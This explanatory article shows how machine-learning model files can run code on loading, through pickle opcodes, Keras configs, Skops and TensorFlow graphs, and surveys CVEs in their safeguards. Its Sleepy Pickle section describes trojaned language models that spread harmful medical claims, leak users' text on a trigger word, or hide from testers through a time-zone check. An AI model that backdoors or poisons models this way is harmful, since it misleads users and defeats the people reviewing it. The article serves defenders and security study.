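# The misconception that trained model weights are inert data

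## What does a model file contain, and what happens when it is loaded?

A machine-learning model is a calculation that uses numbers learned in training. Developers specify the operations and their order, and training adjusts the numbers until the results are useful. Developers save these numbers, called weights, in files and often publish them on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where anyone can download a model and run it. Many people who do so think of the file as inert data that a computer can open without running anything. This is true of some files but not others. The confusion arises partly because "model file" can mean either a bare list of numbers or a package that contains instructions, and the two can look alike from the outside.

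### The belief in its strongest form

People who believe that trained weights are inert reason that training produces numbers, and that numbers, however many there are, cannot delete a folder or open a network connection by themselves. They conclude that a file of weights should be as safe to open as a digital photograph, which is also a long row of numbers and which people open from strangers every day.

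Model weights are numbers, and lawmakers have defined them that way. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. At a 2025 developers' conference, workshop participants loaded GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from CSV files, which are plain-text tables. The organiser, AI Engineer (2025), describes the files as "large tables of numbers, rather than an opaque executable". Ian O’Byrne, an educator, similarly writes on his blog that TinyLlama, a small language model he downloaded, has no "executable files".

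Other people who work with the same technology hold nearly the opposite view. Apache Spark is a system for processing large amounts of data, and its developers write in *ML Security* that loading a model is "fundamentally equivalent to loading and executing code". They say the same of most of the popular machine-learning libraries. tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026), a post by a software commentator, concludes that model files deserve more suspicion than a JPEG.

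Neither view fits every file. The GPT-2 tables are just tables of numbers. A saved Spark model, according to Spark's developers, often also contains processing logic, which Spark evaluates when it loads or runs the model. So whether a model file is comparable to a photograph depends on what it contains besides numbers, and on what the software that opens it does with that other content.

### A layer of 32 bytes

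A model's weights are useless without its architecture, the fixed sequence of calculations that uses them. Guo, Sreepathihalli and Song (2025), in *Using KerasHub for easy end-to-end machine learning workflows with Hugging Face*, explain that developers describe the architecture in code, whereas the weights are numbers that change during training. They point to over 600 variants of a Google model, gemma-2-2b-it, which all share one architecture but have different weights because other developers trained the model further on their own data.

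People use the word "model" loosely. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to its widely used Transformers library, compares the architecture to a skeleton, calls the weights for a given architecture a "checkpoint", and warns that people use "model" for either. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI (version 1.0) says a model includes the architecture, the parameters (including weights) and the code for running it. Someone who says that a model is only numbers is usually mistaking the parameters for the whole model.

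A very small example makes the division easier to see. A linear layer is one of the basic building blocks of neural networks. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one further number, a bias. Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs. In PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, such a layer keeps its weights in a grid with one row per output and one column per input, and keeps one bias per output. That makes six weights and two biases. (Biases also come from training, and in common speech "the weights" includes them.) Suppose training has produced these values:

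| | Weight for input 1 | Weight for input 2 | Weight for input 3 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

Given the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the first output is 1×1 + 0×2 + 2×3 + 0.5 = 7.5, and the second is 0×1 + 3×2 + 1×3 − 1 = 8.

A computer commonly stores each such number in four bytes, so the whole layer takes 32 bytes. Large models differ mainly in having more numbers. *23rd November 2023* (2023), an entry on Simon Willison's link blog, relays the same arithmetic for Llama 70B, a language model from Meta whose 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, make a 140-gigabyte file.

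Someone who received only the 32 bytes could not tell that they were the layer above. The same bytes could be a layer with four inputs, two outputs and no biases, which also has eight numbers, or a layer with one input and four outputs, which has four weights and four biases. They could also be sixteen two-byte numbers, or 32 pixels of a greyscale image. A usable file therefore has to hold more than these bytes, unless the person who opens it already knows the rest. At the least, someone must supply the name of each array (programmers call these arrays tensors), its shape, its number type and its starting position. The rest of the file determines what the software does with the 32 bytes.

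### Saving, loading and running

Serialization means converting a model into a stored representation, such as binary or JSON (a plain-text format for structured data), and deserialization means restoring the model from it (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025, *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*). The software that restores the model is called the loader.

Hugging Face's guide sets out the loader's work in three steps. The loader creates a model with random weights, reads the trained weights, and puts them in place of the random ones. For the small layer, this means making room in memory for a grid of two rows and three columns and a pair of biases, all with arbitrary starting values, and then overwriting those eight values with the eight from the file. (Newer versions of the library avoid holding both sets in memory at once, which matters when one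 set runs to 140 gigabytes.)

At that point the layer is ready, but it hasn't computed anything from an input. It does that later, during inference, when somebody gives it the 1, 2 and 3 and it returns 7.5 and 8. Photographs have no close equivalent to inference. The comparison with opening a photograph is about loading, because most people worry about an unfamiliar file when they open it.

The loader needs the model's architecture before it can take its first step, creating a model with random weights. The architecture may already be on the user's machine, in a library or in code the user has written, or it may come with the download.

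### Weights alone, or a whole model

Some model files hold only weights, so the user must supply the architecture, while others hold enough for the loader to rebuild the whole model with a single command. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) classified the official saving methods of five widely used machine-learning libraries by this distinction.

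| Library | Saves only weights | Can restore the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | `.h5` weights file | `.keras` archive, or an older kind of `.h5` file |
| TensorFlow | training checkpoint | SavedModel directory |
| PyTorch | saved state dictionary | saved model object |
| scikit-learn | none listed | pickle-type file, Skops archive or ONNX file |
| XGBoost | none listed | JSON or UBJSON file |

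The distinction is not always sharp. XGBoost, for example, builds only one family of models, with a closed structure, so its ordinary file is enough to restore a model.

PyTorch can save a model in two ways. The recommended way is to save a state dictionary, a table that pairs the name of each array with its values. For a small layer with three inputs and two outputs, the table would have two entries, a two-by-three grid of weights and a list of two biases. The user must build the layer in code before loading the values into it. The other way is to save the entire model object, which takes less typing. PyTorch saves with pickle, Python's built-in serialization format. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), the official PyTorch tutorial, explains that pickle does not store the class, the code that defines what the model computes. It stores a path to the file that contains the class,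 and the loader follows that path. Loading can fail if the user has since moved or rewritten the code.

File names are little help in telling a state dictionary from an entire model. Inkawhich gives `.pt` and `.pth` as the conventional endings for both. Casey and colleagues searched for sixteen endings when they studied model files on Hugging Face, and they examined each file's contents, beginning with the first few bytes, to find out how a developer had saved it.

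A checkpoint file may hold more numbers than the model needs. A developer who wants to resume training later also saves the state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the number of passes through the training data so far and the latest error score. Such a checkpoint is often two to three times as large as the model alone, according to Inkawhich. All of this extra material is data, not code.

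Digregorio and colleagues distinguish what a model file contains from how its format represents those contents. Some formats describe a model declaratively, as a list of parts and settings, such as one linear layer with three inputs and two outputs. Others, such as pickle, serialize the program's own objects directly. A PyTorch state dictionary holds only weights, but PyTorch saves it with pickle, whose files are instructions that the loader carries out. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* identifies pickle as the default format for PyTorch weights. Much of the practical trouble with the belief that weights are inert data comes from this difference between contents and format, because a user can be right that a file holds only weights and still be wrong about what happens when it is opened.

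### What else comes with the download

People who download a model from a hub usually get a repository, which is a folder of files under one name, rather than a single file. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), a paper on how institutions admit outside software, lists things a repository may contain: weights, configuration, tokenizer files, custom code, evaluation material, datasets and deployment instructions. The paper describes some of these as inert and others as executable.

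The configuration is usually a short file named `config.json` that records settings such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) calls it the "mandatory structural blueprint". A library on the user's machine normally contains the code for the model's calculations and uses these settings to build the right version of the architecture.

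A language model also needs a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, gives each piece a number, and turns the model's numerical output back into text. Models that hold conversations also need a chat template, a small program that puts a conversation into the exact text format the model saw in training. *Understand open weights*, a developer's online course, notes that a wrong template can make good weights behave badly. The course describes how a prompt passes through the template, then the tokenizer, then the architecture with its weights, before the output is converted back into text.

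A model comes with Python code when its architecture is new. If a developer invents a different way of representing word order, no existing library contains the calculation, and the trained weights are useless without it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) gives this as the technical reason why models, unlike traditional data files, may need their own code. The developer ships the weights and the Python files together, and the user's library can download and run both. This is a legitimate practice, but it means that the user has installed a program.

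*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) compares model hubs with ordinary software distribution and finds that people often share model files, which users load through a library and do not inspect as source code. In the United States, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LC LLM Model Download Decision Guide* advises the laboratory's users to treat model downloads like software installs. The guide prefers plain, well-documented weight files from trusted sources and rates bundles with opaque loaders or complex startup scripts as high risk. It rates safetensors, a format that stores tensors and a short description of them, as low risk as long as the user does not turn on options that load additional code or templates. It separately warns about the content other than weights in GGUF, a single-file format for running language models locally.

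### Three questions about a model file

"Is it safe to open?" bundles together three questions, and a file can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Does the file or its repository direct the loader to run something?
2. Can a malformed file exploit a bug in the loader?
3. What do the numbers make the model do at inference?

Any directions to the loader are in what surrounds the 32 bytes. A file might give only names, shapes and positions, in which case the loader only copies numbers into memory. Or it might name functions for the loader to call, or come with Python files for the library to run. An ordinary photograph has nothing of the kind, which is why the comparison with a photograph most often fails here. Whether a model includes such directions, and whether they are followed, depends on the format, the loader's settings and the rest of the repository.

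Loader bugs are a separate problem, because a file need not contain any instructions to trigger them. Suppose the description of the small layer specifies eight four-byte numbers, but the file holds only twenty bytes of them. A loader that compares the two sizes will reject the file, but one that doesn't may read memory that has nothing to do with the model. Image viewers can have similar bugs, since they also interpret files from strangers. A defender of the belief can fairly reply that nobody calls photographs programs for that reason, and that the remedy is to repair the software.

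The question about inference remains even when the loader has no bugs and the file doesn't make it run any other code. Changing one weight in the small layer, the 2 in the first row, to −2 leaves the file's length and the loader's steps the same, but the inputs 1, 2 and 3 now give a first output of −4.5 instead of 7.5. A mail program that files a message as spam when that output is above zero would now put this message in the inbox. A person can work out this effect by hand with eight numbers, but not with billions. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) states more generally that a checkpoint encodes behaviour in its learned numbers, and that inspection alone does not reveal that behaviour. Someone can also train a backdoor into a model, so that the changed behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

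## How can opening a file of weights run code?

Pickle can save almost any Python object because it stores instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can run code when the file is loaded. A format limited to fixed types, such as text, numbers and lists, cannot describe a class that a user has defined. Pickle stores these instructions even when the object holds only weights.

### The pickle machine

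*Never a dill moment*, a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, describes pickle files as compiled programs that run on a small virtual machine. The machine reads instructions (opcodes) one at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, adding and removing items at the top. To rebuild a list that contains the number 1, the text "2" and a small dictionary, the machine puts an empty list on the stack, then 1, then "2", then an empty dictionary. It adds 3 and 4 to the stack, then takes both off to store 4 in the dictionary under the key 3. Then it moves the three items into the list. When it reaches the STOP instruction, the item on top of the stack becomes the result of loading.

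A list of plain values needs no more than this. For other kinds of object, the machine must find and call a function or class, and it has instructions for doing so.

| Instruction | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Reads the names of a module and of a function or class from the file, imports the module, and puts the function or class on the stack |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Does the same with names that it takes from the stack |
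| REDUCE | Takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result on the stack |
| BUILD | Takes saved settings off the stack and puts them into the object underneath |

The pickle machine can call functions that use loops, conditions and arithmetic, though it has none of these itself. Trail of Bits concedes that their absence could reasonably lead a reader of the specification to think the machine harmless. The GLOBAL instruction can do damage even without REDUCE, because it imports a module, and Python runs a module's code when importing it.

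These instructions have a legitimate use in rebuilding saved objects. When Python saves an object, it can call the object's `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. For the fraction 3/4, the method could return the fraction class and the numbers 3 and 4. Pickle records the class as a GLOBAL instruction, followed by the two numbers and a REDUCE instruction. On loading, the machine calls the class with 3 and 4 and gets 3/4. `__reduce__` can also return settings, which the BUILD instruction restores afterwards.

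The `__reduce__` method runs on the machine of the person who saves the file. The file stores only the method's output, which specifies a function to call on loading and its arguments. Python doesn't check that this function has anything to do with the object. An attacker can write a class whose `__reduce__` returns an unrelated function, or edit the instructions in an existing file directly.

Suppose someone adds four instructions to the front of a pickle that holds a small layer, and the instructions only print a line.

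| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Finds Python's built-in `print` function | `print` |
| Push a text | Reads the word "Hello" from the file | `print`, "Hello" |
| Make arguments | Wraps the word as a set of arguments | `print`, ("Hello") |
| REDUCE | Calls `print`, and "Hello" appears on the screen | `None` |
| The original instructions | Rebuild the layer | `None`, layer |
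| STOP | Returns the top item | |

`print` returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing". That value stays at the bottom of the stack, where no later instruction uses it, and the program receives the same layer as before. Trail of Bits ran this kind of test with Fickling, its tool for examining and editing pickles. The altered file printed "Hello World!" and then loaded the original list intact.

As Hugging Face explains, a pickle can't contain a function of its own and can only refer to functions that already exist on the user's machine. This restriction offers little protection in practice, because an attacker would use `exec`, a built-in Python function that runs any Python program given to it as text. The pickle can hold that text, whatever its length.

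### The small layer as a PyTorch file

Suppose the developer of the layer with six weights and two biases (32 bytes in all) saves the layer's state dictionary with PyTorch. Since version 1.6, PyTorch has written such files as uncompressed ZIP archives. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) describes the layout, which for this layer is as follows.

| Entry in the archive | Contents |
|---|---|
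| `data.pkl` | A pickle with the names, shapes and number types of the arrays, and the instructions for rebuilding them |
| `byteorder` | The word "little" or "big", for the order in which the machine stores the bytes of a number |
| `data/0` | 24 bytes, the six weights |
| `data/1` | 8 bytes, the two biases |
| `version` | A version number |

The raw numbers are stored in separate entries, outside the pickle. Nothing in `data/0` or `data/1` can run, so people who think of weights as inert are right about these bytes, which make up nearly the whole file in a large model. But the loader needs `data.pkl` to interpret them, so it carries out the pickle's instructions.

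For the small layer those instructions amount to this:

1. GLOBAL finds `OrderedDict`, Python's class for a table that keeps its entries in order, and REDUCE calls it to make an empty table.
2. The machine puts the name "weight" on the stack.
3. GLOBAL finds a PyTorch function for rebuilding arrays.
4. The machine collects the arguments: a reference to `data/0`, a starting position of 0, a shape of two rows by three columns, and the number of places to move in memory for the next row (three) and the next column (one).
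5. REDUCE calls the function, which returns the grid of weights.
6. The machine does the same for "bias", with `data/1` and a length of two.
7. It stores both arrays in the table. BUILD attaches a little version information, and STOP returns the table.

Loading even a harmless PyTorch checkpoint that holds eight numbers involves at least three function calls, so a rule against calling functions during loading would block ordinary checkpoints as well as malicious ones.

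PyTorch rebuilds arrays in this roundabout way because two arrays can share the same numbers in memory. In PyTorch's own example, a user saves an array of the numbers from 1 to 9 and a second array that is a view of the even ones. When the user loads both and doubles the second array, the even numbers in the first double too. The rebuilding function restores this link from the starting position and step sizes. But its arguments are plain numbers, so a loader that already knew how to build arrays could use them without a function name in the file, as some formats without pickle do.

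A malicious checkpoint uses the same kinds of instruction as a benign one, but with a different name in them. Casey and colleagues print the instructions of two model pickles. The benign file names the model's class, and the loader creates an object from it. The malicious file first names `exec` and passes it a command that deletes the files on the machine. It then names the model's class, as the benign file does.

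Since the names are in the file, a program can list them without running any of the file's instructions. Hugging Face does this for every pickle that users upload, shows the list next to the file and highlights suspicious entries, but warns that the check is not foolproof. A scanner has to identify which of thousands of functions in hundreds of libraries could do harm. Fickling can also check a file, but even when it finds nothing, it warns the user not to load a file from an untrusted source.

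### Why the user may notice nothing

A doctored file still loads as a working model. The extra call runs while the loader rebuilds the arrays, which takes a while anyway for a large model, and it leaves the result on top of the stack unchanged. When the user then tries the model on a few inputs, it gives good answers. This test can't reveal the call, because the call finished before the first input.

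Code that runs when a weights file is opened has the same access to the machine as the user's own Python program. Trail of Bits altered a model from an official PyTorch tutorial so that loading it listed the files in the current folder and sent them to a remote server. The people most likely to load such a model often keep their own models and unpublished code in that folder.

An attacker's code starts on an unfamiliar machine, where a firewall or a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can reach) may stop it from sending or damaging anything. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, a 2024 post by the company Trail of Bits, describes a technique called Sleepy Pickle that addresses this difficulty by attacking the model, which is certain to be there because it arrives in the same file.

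### Sleepy Pickle

In a Sleepy Pickle attack, the added instructions run after the loader has rebuilt the model, and they change the model in memory. They can overwrite some of the weights or replace the model's methods, the functions that take in a user's text and return the answer.

In the small layer, for example, the first kind of change could replace a weight of 2 with −2. The loader copies the 2 from the file into memory, and the added code overwrites that copy. The 24 bytes in `data/0` still match the publisher's original.

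Trail of Bits tried this on GPT-2-XL. The team computed a patch that made the model treat drinking bleach as a cure for flu but left the rest of its knowledge unchanged. To do so, they used a variant of Rank One Model Editing, a method that alters a single fact in a language model by changing a small part of its weights. They then took a pickle of the unaltered model and appended code that applied the patch on loading, which increased the file size by less than 0.1%. The code checked the computer's time zone to decide whether to apply the patch. A tester in a country where the patch was not applied could therefore load the file, question the model about flu, and approve it for users in a country where the patch was applied.

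Two further demonstrations replaced the model's methods without changing its weights. In one, the altered model recorded the private text that users gave it and returned all of it to anyone whose input contained a secret trigger word. A firewall would not stop this, because the stolen text leaves through the application's normal output. In the other, a model that summarised web pages added malicious links to its summaries.

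Trail of Bits writes that the exploit leaves no trace on disk, but this is true only of the altered model, which exists only in memory. The code that alters it is in the pickle, where a person who reads the instructions can find it. That pickle need not be the model's own file. According to Trail of Bits, an attacker can put the code into another pickle that the same program loads, and it will corrupt a model that came from a trustworthy source. The security company's demonstrations, run on its own machines, show that the technique works, but not how often anyone uses it.

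In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cites a real case in which an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance attacked training on a large cluster, partly by inserting code into model checkpoints. The dangerous files came from a colleague, whom people tend to trust more than a stranger.

### A loader with a list of permitted functions

PyTorch's developers responded by adding an option that restricts the machine that reads the pickle. *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the change that introduced it, gives its purpose as stopping arbitrary code execution during unpickling. The option limits a file's contents to simple Python values, such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, and to PyTorch's own arrays and their parts. It came with version 1.13 in 2022 and was off by default.

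With the option on, GLOBAL no longer imports anything. Instead, the loader looks up each name in a fixed table, according to the comments in *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, Debian's copy of the loader's source code. The table contains the array types, `OrderedDict` and the functions that rebuild arrays. BUILD works only on three types of object. The file for the small layer loads as before, since every name in it is in the table. When the loader opens the file with the added `print` call, it stops at the first instruction because `print` is not in the table, and the user gets an error message instead of "Hello".

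This is an allowlist, so the developers don't have to foresee every dangerous function, as they would with a scanner. The loader blocks everything they haven't listed.

For more than two years users had to know about the option and ask for it. From version 2.4 PyTorch warned that the default would change, and in version 2.6, of 29 January 2025, it did. PyTorch (2025) called the change an important security improvement and acknowledged that it breaks compatibility with existing programs. A program that doesn't mention `weights_only` now gets the restricted loader, unless it passes in a pickle module of its own. (The same command can also open safetensors files, which contain no pickle, since version 2.13, PyTorch (2026) reports.)

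The new default mainly broke the loading of whole saved models. The restricted loader accepts state dictionaries of plain arrays, but it rejects a saved model object because the object names a class that isn't on the allowlist. It also rejects arrays from NumPy, a widely used numerical library, until the user permits the types involved. The error message tells the user to either add the missing name to the allowlist or turn the option off, and warns that turning it off can result in arbitrary code execution. For old checkpoints that contain a whole model, PyTorch recommends turning the option off, which restores the full pickle machine. An administrator can force the option on for every call in a program with an environment variable, which is set outside the program's code. Another environment variable restores the old default.

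Adding a name to the allowlist is less drastic but still risky, because once a function is on the list, any file can make the loader call it with arguments chosen by the file's author. PyTorch includes a command that lists the names in a checkpoint that the loader would refuse, so users can examine them before loading the file. The command can miss types that arise only during loading.

### Flaws in the restricted loader

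Security researchers had doubted this kind of defence for years. Trail of Bits wrote that attackers can almost always get round a restricted unpickler, and repeated in its Sleepy Pickle post that such loaders are ineffective against a determined attacker. PyTorch's loader is stricter than most of its kind, yet it has had at least two serious flaws.

OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (April 2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a critical flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10, in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. A file could run commands on the user's machine even with `weights_only` on. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointed out that people who knew of the danger relied on this option because PyTorch's documentation presented it as safe. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces that report. The flaw seems to have arisen because the loading command passed one kind of archive to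 a different loader that the allowlist did not cover.

Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and also turned the option on by default. Users who had kept up to date since January were therefore protected from this flaw before it was made public. The flaw affected careful users of older versions, who had turned the option on themselves and had reason to believe they were safe.

OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) records another flaw, from January 2026, which Zhou also discovered. Exploiting it requires no forbidden function. The restricted loader allowed an instruction for filling dictionaries to act on other objects. It also failed to check that the number of elements a file declared for an array matched the amount of data the file held. Either mistake lets a file corrupt the loader's memory, and an attacker may then be able to run code. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), the United States government's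 record of the flaw, also qualifies this with "potentially". Version 2.10.0 fixes the flaw.

Many computers still have older versions of PyTorch. In June 2026, Debian's page tracking the flaw, *CVE-2026-24747*, listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases, versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable. The 2.6.0 package has the safer default but not the later repair.

The two flaws have different implications for the belief that weights are data. The 2025 flaw let a file make the loader run code, which the option exists to prevent. The memory flaw is the kind of bug that image viewers also have. Users can lose files to either, but developers should care about the difference because an allowlist can't prevent memory errors in the code that enforces it.

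### What the option guarantees

When the restricted loader works as its developers intend, it imports no module at a file's request and calls no function outside the allowlist. This blocks the `print` example, `exec`, and the code in a Sleepy Pickle file, because each depends on a name that isn't on the allowlist.

According to PyTorch, the option has limits. A file can still crash the loader or exhaust the machine's resources. Memory corruption remains possible during loading, though the developers try to prevent it. It can also happen afterwards, if a user's program trusts an array from the file. For example, if the program uses the array's values as positions to write to, a position far out of range can make it write into memory that belongs to something else.

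The option also has no effect on the weights themselves, so a file with altered weights loads without complaint.

A file that passes the restricted loader yields only a table of arrays, so the code for the architecture has to come from elsewhere, such as an established library, the user's own project, or Python files that the model's author published next to the weights. `weights_only` does not restrict this code, which has full access to the machine.

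## Does a file that uses JSON or a graph avoid the problem?

Someone who has just learned how pickle works may think that only pickle is dangerous, and that a model is safe if it is saved as JSON or as a computation graph (a stored description of the model as named operations and the connections between them). This is partly right, because JSON can express only text, numbers, true and false, lists and tables. A program that reads a JSON file gets back only these values and calls none of the functions that the text may mention.

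The loader still has to turn those values into a model by building the layers that the text describes. Some loaders do this by finding and calling whatever function the text names.

### How Keras builds a model from text

Keras is a popular library for building neural networks. Its `.keras` file is a ZIP archive that keeps the weights in one file and a description of the architecture in another, `config.json`. The small layer with three inputs and two outputs would have an entry there that looks roughly like this:

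| Label in `config.json` | Value |
|---|---|
| `module` | `keras.layers` |
| `class_name` | `Dense` |
| `config` | two outputs, with biases |
| `build_config` | three inputs |

`Dense` is Keras's name for a linear layer. The loader imports the module `keras.layers`, finds the `Dense` class and calls it with the settings. Then it copies in the six weights and two biases. A pickle would do the same with GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions. Digregorio and colleagues therefore argue that JSON in Keras represents the structure of executable code, and that safety depends on the checks the loader makes while it turns text into objects.

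A loader that supported only a fixed set of layers would not need to import code named in a file. But Keras users also write and save their own layers. They can do this with the Lambda layer, which wraps any Python function, such as one that doubles its input. To save the layer, Keras converts the function's compiled code into text and puts it in the configuration, which is still valid JSON but now contains a program.

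HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), a post by a security company, shows how little an attacker has to do. The researchers added a Lambda layer to an existing model in Keras's older format, `.h5`, and the layer printed a message as soon as they loaded the file. They also found a model called `exploit.h5`, which somebody had uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, on Christmas Day 2022. Its Lambda layer only printed "INFECTED", so it was probably a test.

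Keras 2.13 introduced `safe_mode`, a default setting that stops Keras from rebuilding the code in a Lambda layer. A `.keras` file without such code then looks like pure data, and Keras's documentation mentions arbitrary code execution only as a risk of turning the setting off.

### Ways around safe mode

Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of Keras and of Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, because the developers of both presented their formats as safer ways to share whole models. They found six flaws, three of them in Keras, and each let a file run an attacker's code when loaded.

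Keras's `safe_mode` blocked code inside Lambda layers, but the configuration could still name any Python module and any function in it (CVE-2025-1550). If the name led to a function, the loader made no further checks. An attacker could therefore list Python's function for starting other programs as a layer, and supply the command in the part of the configuration that describes the layer's input. Keras 3.9, released in March 2025, limited imports to a short list of modules, most of them Keras's own.

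This allowlist was too coarse, because Keras's own modules contain functions that an attacker can misuse. A Lambda layer can refer to an existing function by name instead of carrying code, and the loader checked only that the function came from a permitted module. In the researchers' demonstration (CVE-2025-9906), a file invoked an internal Keras function that switched `safe_mode` off, then invoked Keras's loading function again without that protection. A related vulnerability, CVE-2025-8747, involves an internal function that downloads files. Andrey Polkovnichenko of the security company JFrog reported it independently. Keras's developers responded by accepting only objects of a type that Keras is meant to save, and by blocking several internal functions by name. PyTorch's restricted loader is less exposed to this mistake because its allowlist names individual functions.

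An ordinary malicious Lambda layer was enough to exploit CVE-2025-9905. Users could set `safe_mode=True` when loading an older `.h5` file, but Keras never passed the setting to the code that reads such files, so it loaded them without any checks or warning. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10. Keras 3.11.3 applies the setting to both the older and newer formats.

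Google's security team had first declined to act on the `.h5` flaw. It told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", a barrier that users can rely on to stop an attacker. It said a truly safe mode for this purpose isn't really possible in Python, because "models are code". The team added that it did not speak for Keras's developers, who later fixed the flaw. The team also conceded that `safe_mode` was "maybe a poor name", and the researchers' survey of practitioners suggests that the setting does reassure people.

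HiddenLayer (2025) has since published another loading flaw in Keras, which supports Google's caution, and demonstrated it with `safe_mode` on. Keras's developers released the fix in August 2025, two weeks after the flaw was reported, but the public explanation came only in October.

Researchers found another flaw in 2026. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-12481*, Keras 3.14.0 failed to distinguish between a user who had turned `safe_mode` off and a program that had never set it, so the loader ran the code in a Lambda layer in both cases. The security company Corgea points out that the flaw affects the commands that rebuild a single layer or clone a model, as well as the usual command for loading a whole model. The severity score of 9.8 seems high for a flaw that requires a program to pass untrusted settings to one of these commands, though programs that handle models from strangers sometimes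 do this.

Rapid7 describes another flaw from 2026, which affects Keras versions up to 3.15.0. A `.keras` file can declare an enormous array and make the loader use up the computer's memory until the program crashes, even though the file runs no code. Any loader that doesn't check declared sizes could have this bug, whatever the file format.

Keras also used to allow pickles inside `.npz` files, an uncommon alternative to its usual format for storing weights. Its developers ended this in January 2025, about eleven months after someone reported the problem on a site that pays for reports of security flaws.

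None of these repairs helps a user who stays on an old version. In the three weeks after Keras 3.9 came out it was the most downloaded version, but two versions from 2023 came next, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. (Many downloads are automatic, so these figures do not count people.)

### Skops and its list of trusted types

Skops takes a stricter approach than Keras. Its file is a ZIP archive with a `schema.json` that describes the model as a tree of objects. Before loading a file, the user gets a list of the types in it that Skops doesn't trust by default and approves the ones that look harmless. Skops won't load the file if any type on the list is unapproved. This should work if the list shows everything the loader will use, but in three cases the list was incomplete.

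| Flaw | What Skops checked | What Skops used | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54413 | The class and module that the file gave for an object | A separate entry, naming an attribute to fetch from the object | Version 0.12.0 compares the given class and module with the real object, and lists the attribute for approval |
| CVE-2025-54412 | The module and function names, joined together | Only the function name, which it looked up in Python's `operator` module | Version 0.12.0 insists that the module be `operator` |
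| CVE-2025-54886 | Nothing, if the file was not a ZIP archive | joblib, a loader built on pickle | Version 0.13.0 uses joblib only if the user permits it |

The unchecked attribute in CVE-2025-54413 matters because Python objects hold references to other objects. An attacker could write a file that fetched attributes of attributes, starting from an ordinary scikit-learn model, to reach `exec` and run any program. The user was asked to approve only a harmless type, such as a whole number.

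With CVE-2025-54412, the user might approve a name that looked like part of scikit-learn, but the loader called a general-purpose function that can call anything else. Even a careful review of the list would not have revealed this.

CVE-2025-54886 affected the part of Skops that writes a model card, a page of documentation for a model. Skops loads the model to write the card, and it chose the loader by looking at the file's contents. It therefore passed a pickle renamed to end in `.skops` to joblib without warning the user, so someone who had chosen Skops to avoid pickle could unknowingly run a pickle file.

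### TensorFlow graphs can read and write files

SavedModel, a format from Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, is a folder that holds a computation graph, the weights and sometimes other files. The graph contains TensorFlow operations and no Python code, so programs in other languages can run it too. Nabeel and Starov (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, call the format inherently more secure than pickle because it does not directly run arbitrary Python code.

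TensorFlow's security policy states that models are programs and that using an untrusted one is equivalent to running untrusted code. According to the policy, the available operations are powerful enough that users should assume a graph from an untrusted source can do anything.

The small layer's graph consists of a few arithmetic operations. TensorFlow also has operations for reading files, writing files and listing the contents of a folder, which are useful in legitimate models that need, for example, a vocabulary list. Suppose somebody adds an operation that writes a file to the graph's existing operations. Nothing unusual happens when the loader rebuilds the graph and fills in the eight numbers. When the user later enters 1, 2 and 3, the model returns the correct results, 7.5 and 8, but also writes a new file to the disk.

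HiddenLayer's researchers built such a model in 2023, which added 2 to its input and wrote a file containing "Hello!". Another returned the contents of a secret text file as its answer. Many applications show only a label such as "cat", which would make this theft difficult, so the researchers also made an image model that leaked a file piece by piece when given particular pictures. They reported their concerns to Google, which did not consider them severe enough to track as a security bug and advised users to run untrusted models in a sandbox.

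A graph that can write files can usually get code to run indirectly, by writing something that another program will later execute. In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found 1,083 TensorFlow functions that persist in a saved model and sorted their abilities into five kinds, including file access and sending messages over a network. They used 20 of these functions to build four attacks, which they call TensorAbuse. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* describes what the attacks do when the victim runs the model on an input. One creates a Python file that takes the place of a widely used library, so that the victim's own programs run it later. Another sends a private login key to the attacker, a third reveals the victim's network address, and the last adds the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for login.

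An operation's name may not reveal that it can write files or send data. Nabeel and Starov used a language model to search TensorFlow's source code and found a printing operation that can add text to a file and a debugging operation that can send data to another computer. Their list of operations is stronger evidence than their demonstrations. The demonstration code relies on a TensorFlow feature that calls back into Python, and HiddenLayer notes that this feature is not preserved in a SavedModel. The examples may therefore fail on a victim's machine as published, although Zhu and colleagues' work suggests that attackers have other methods.

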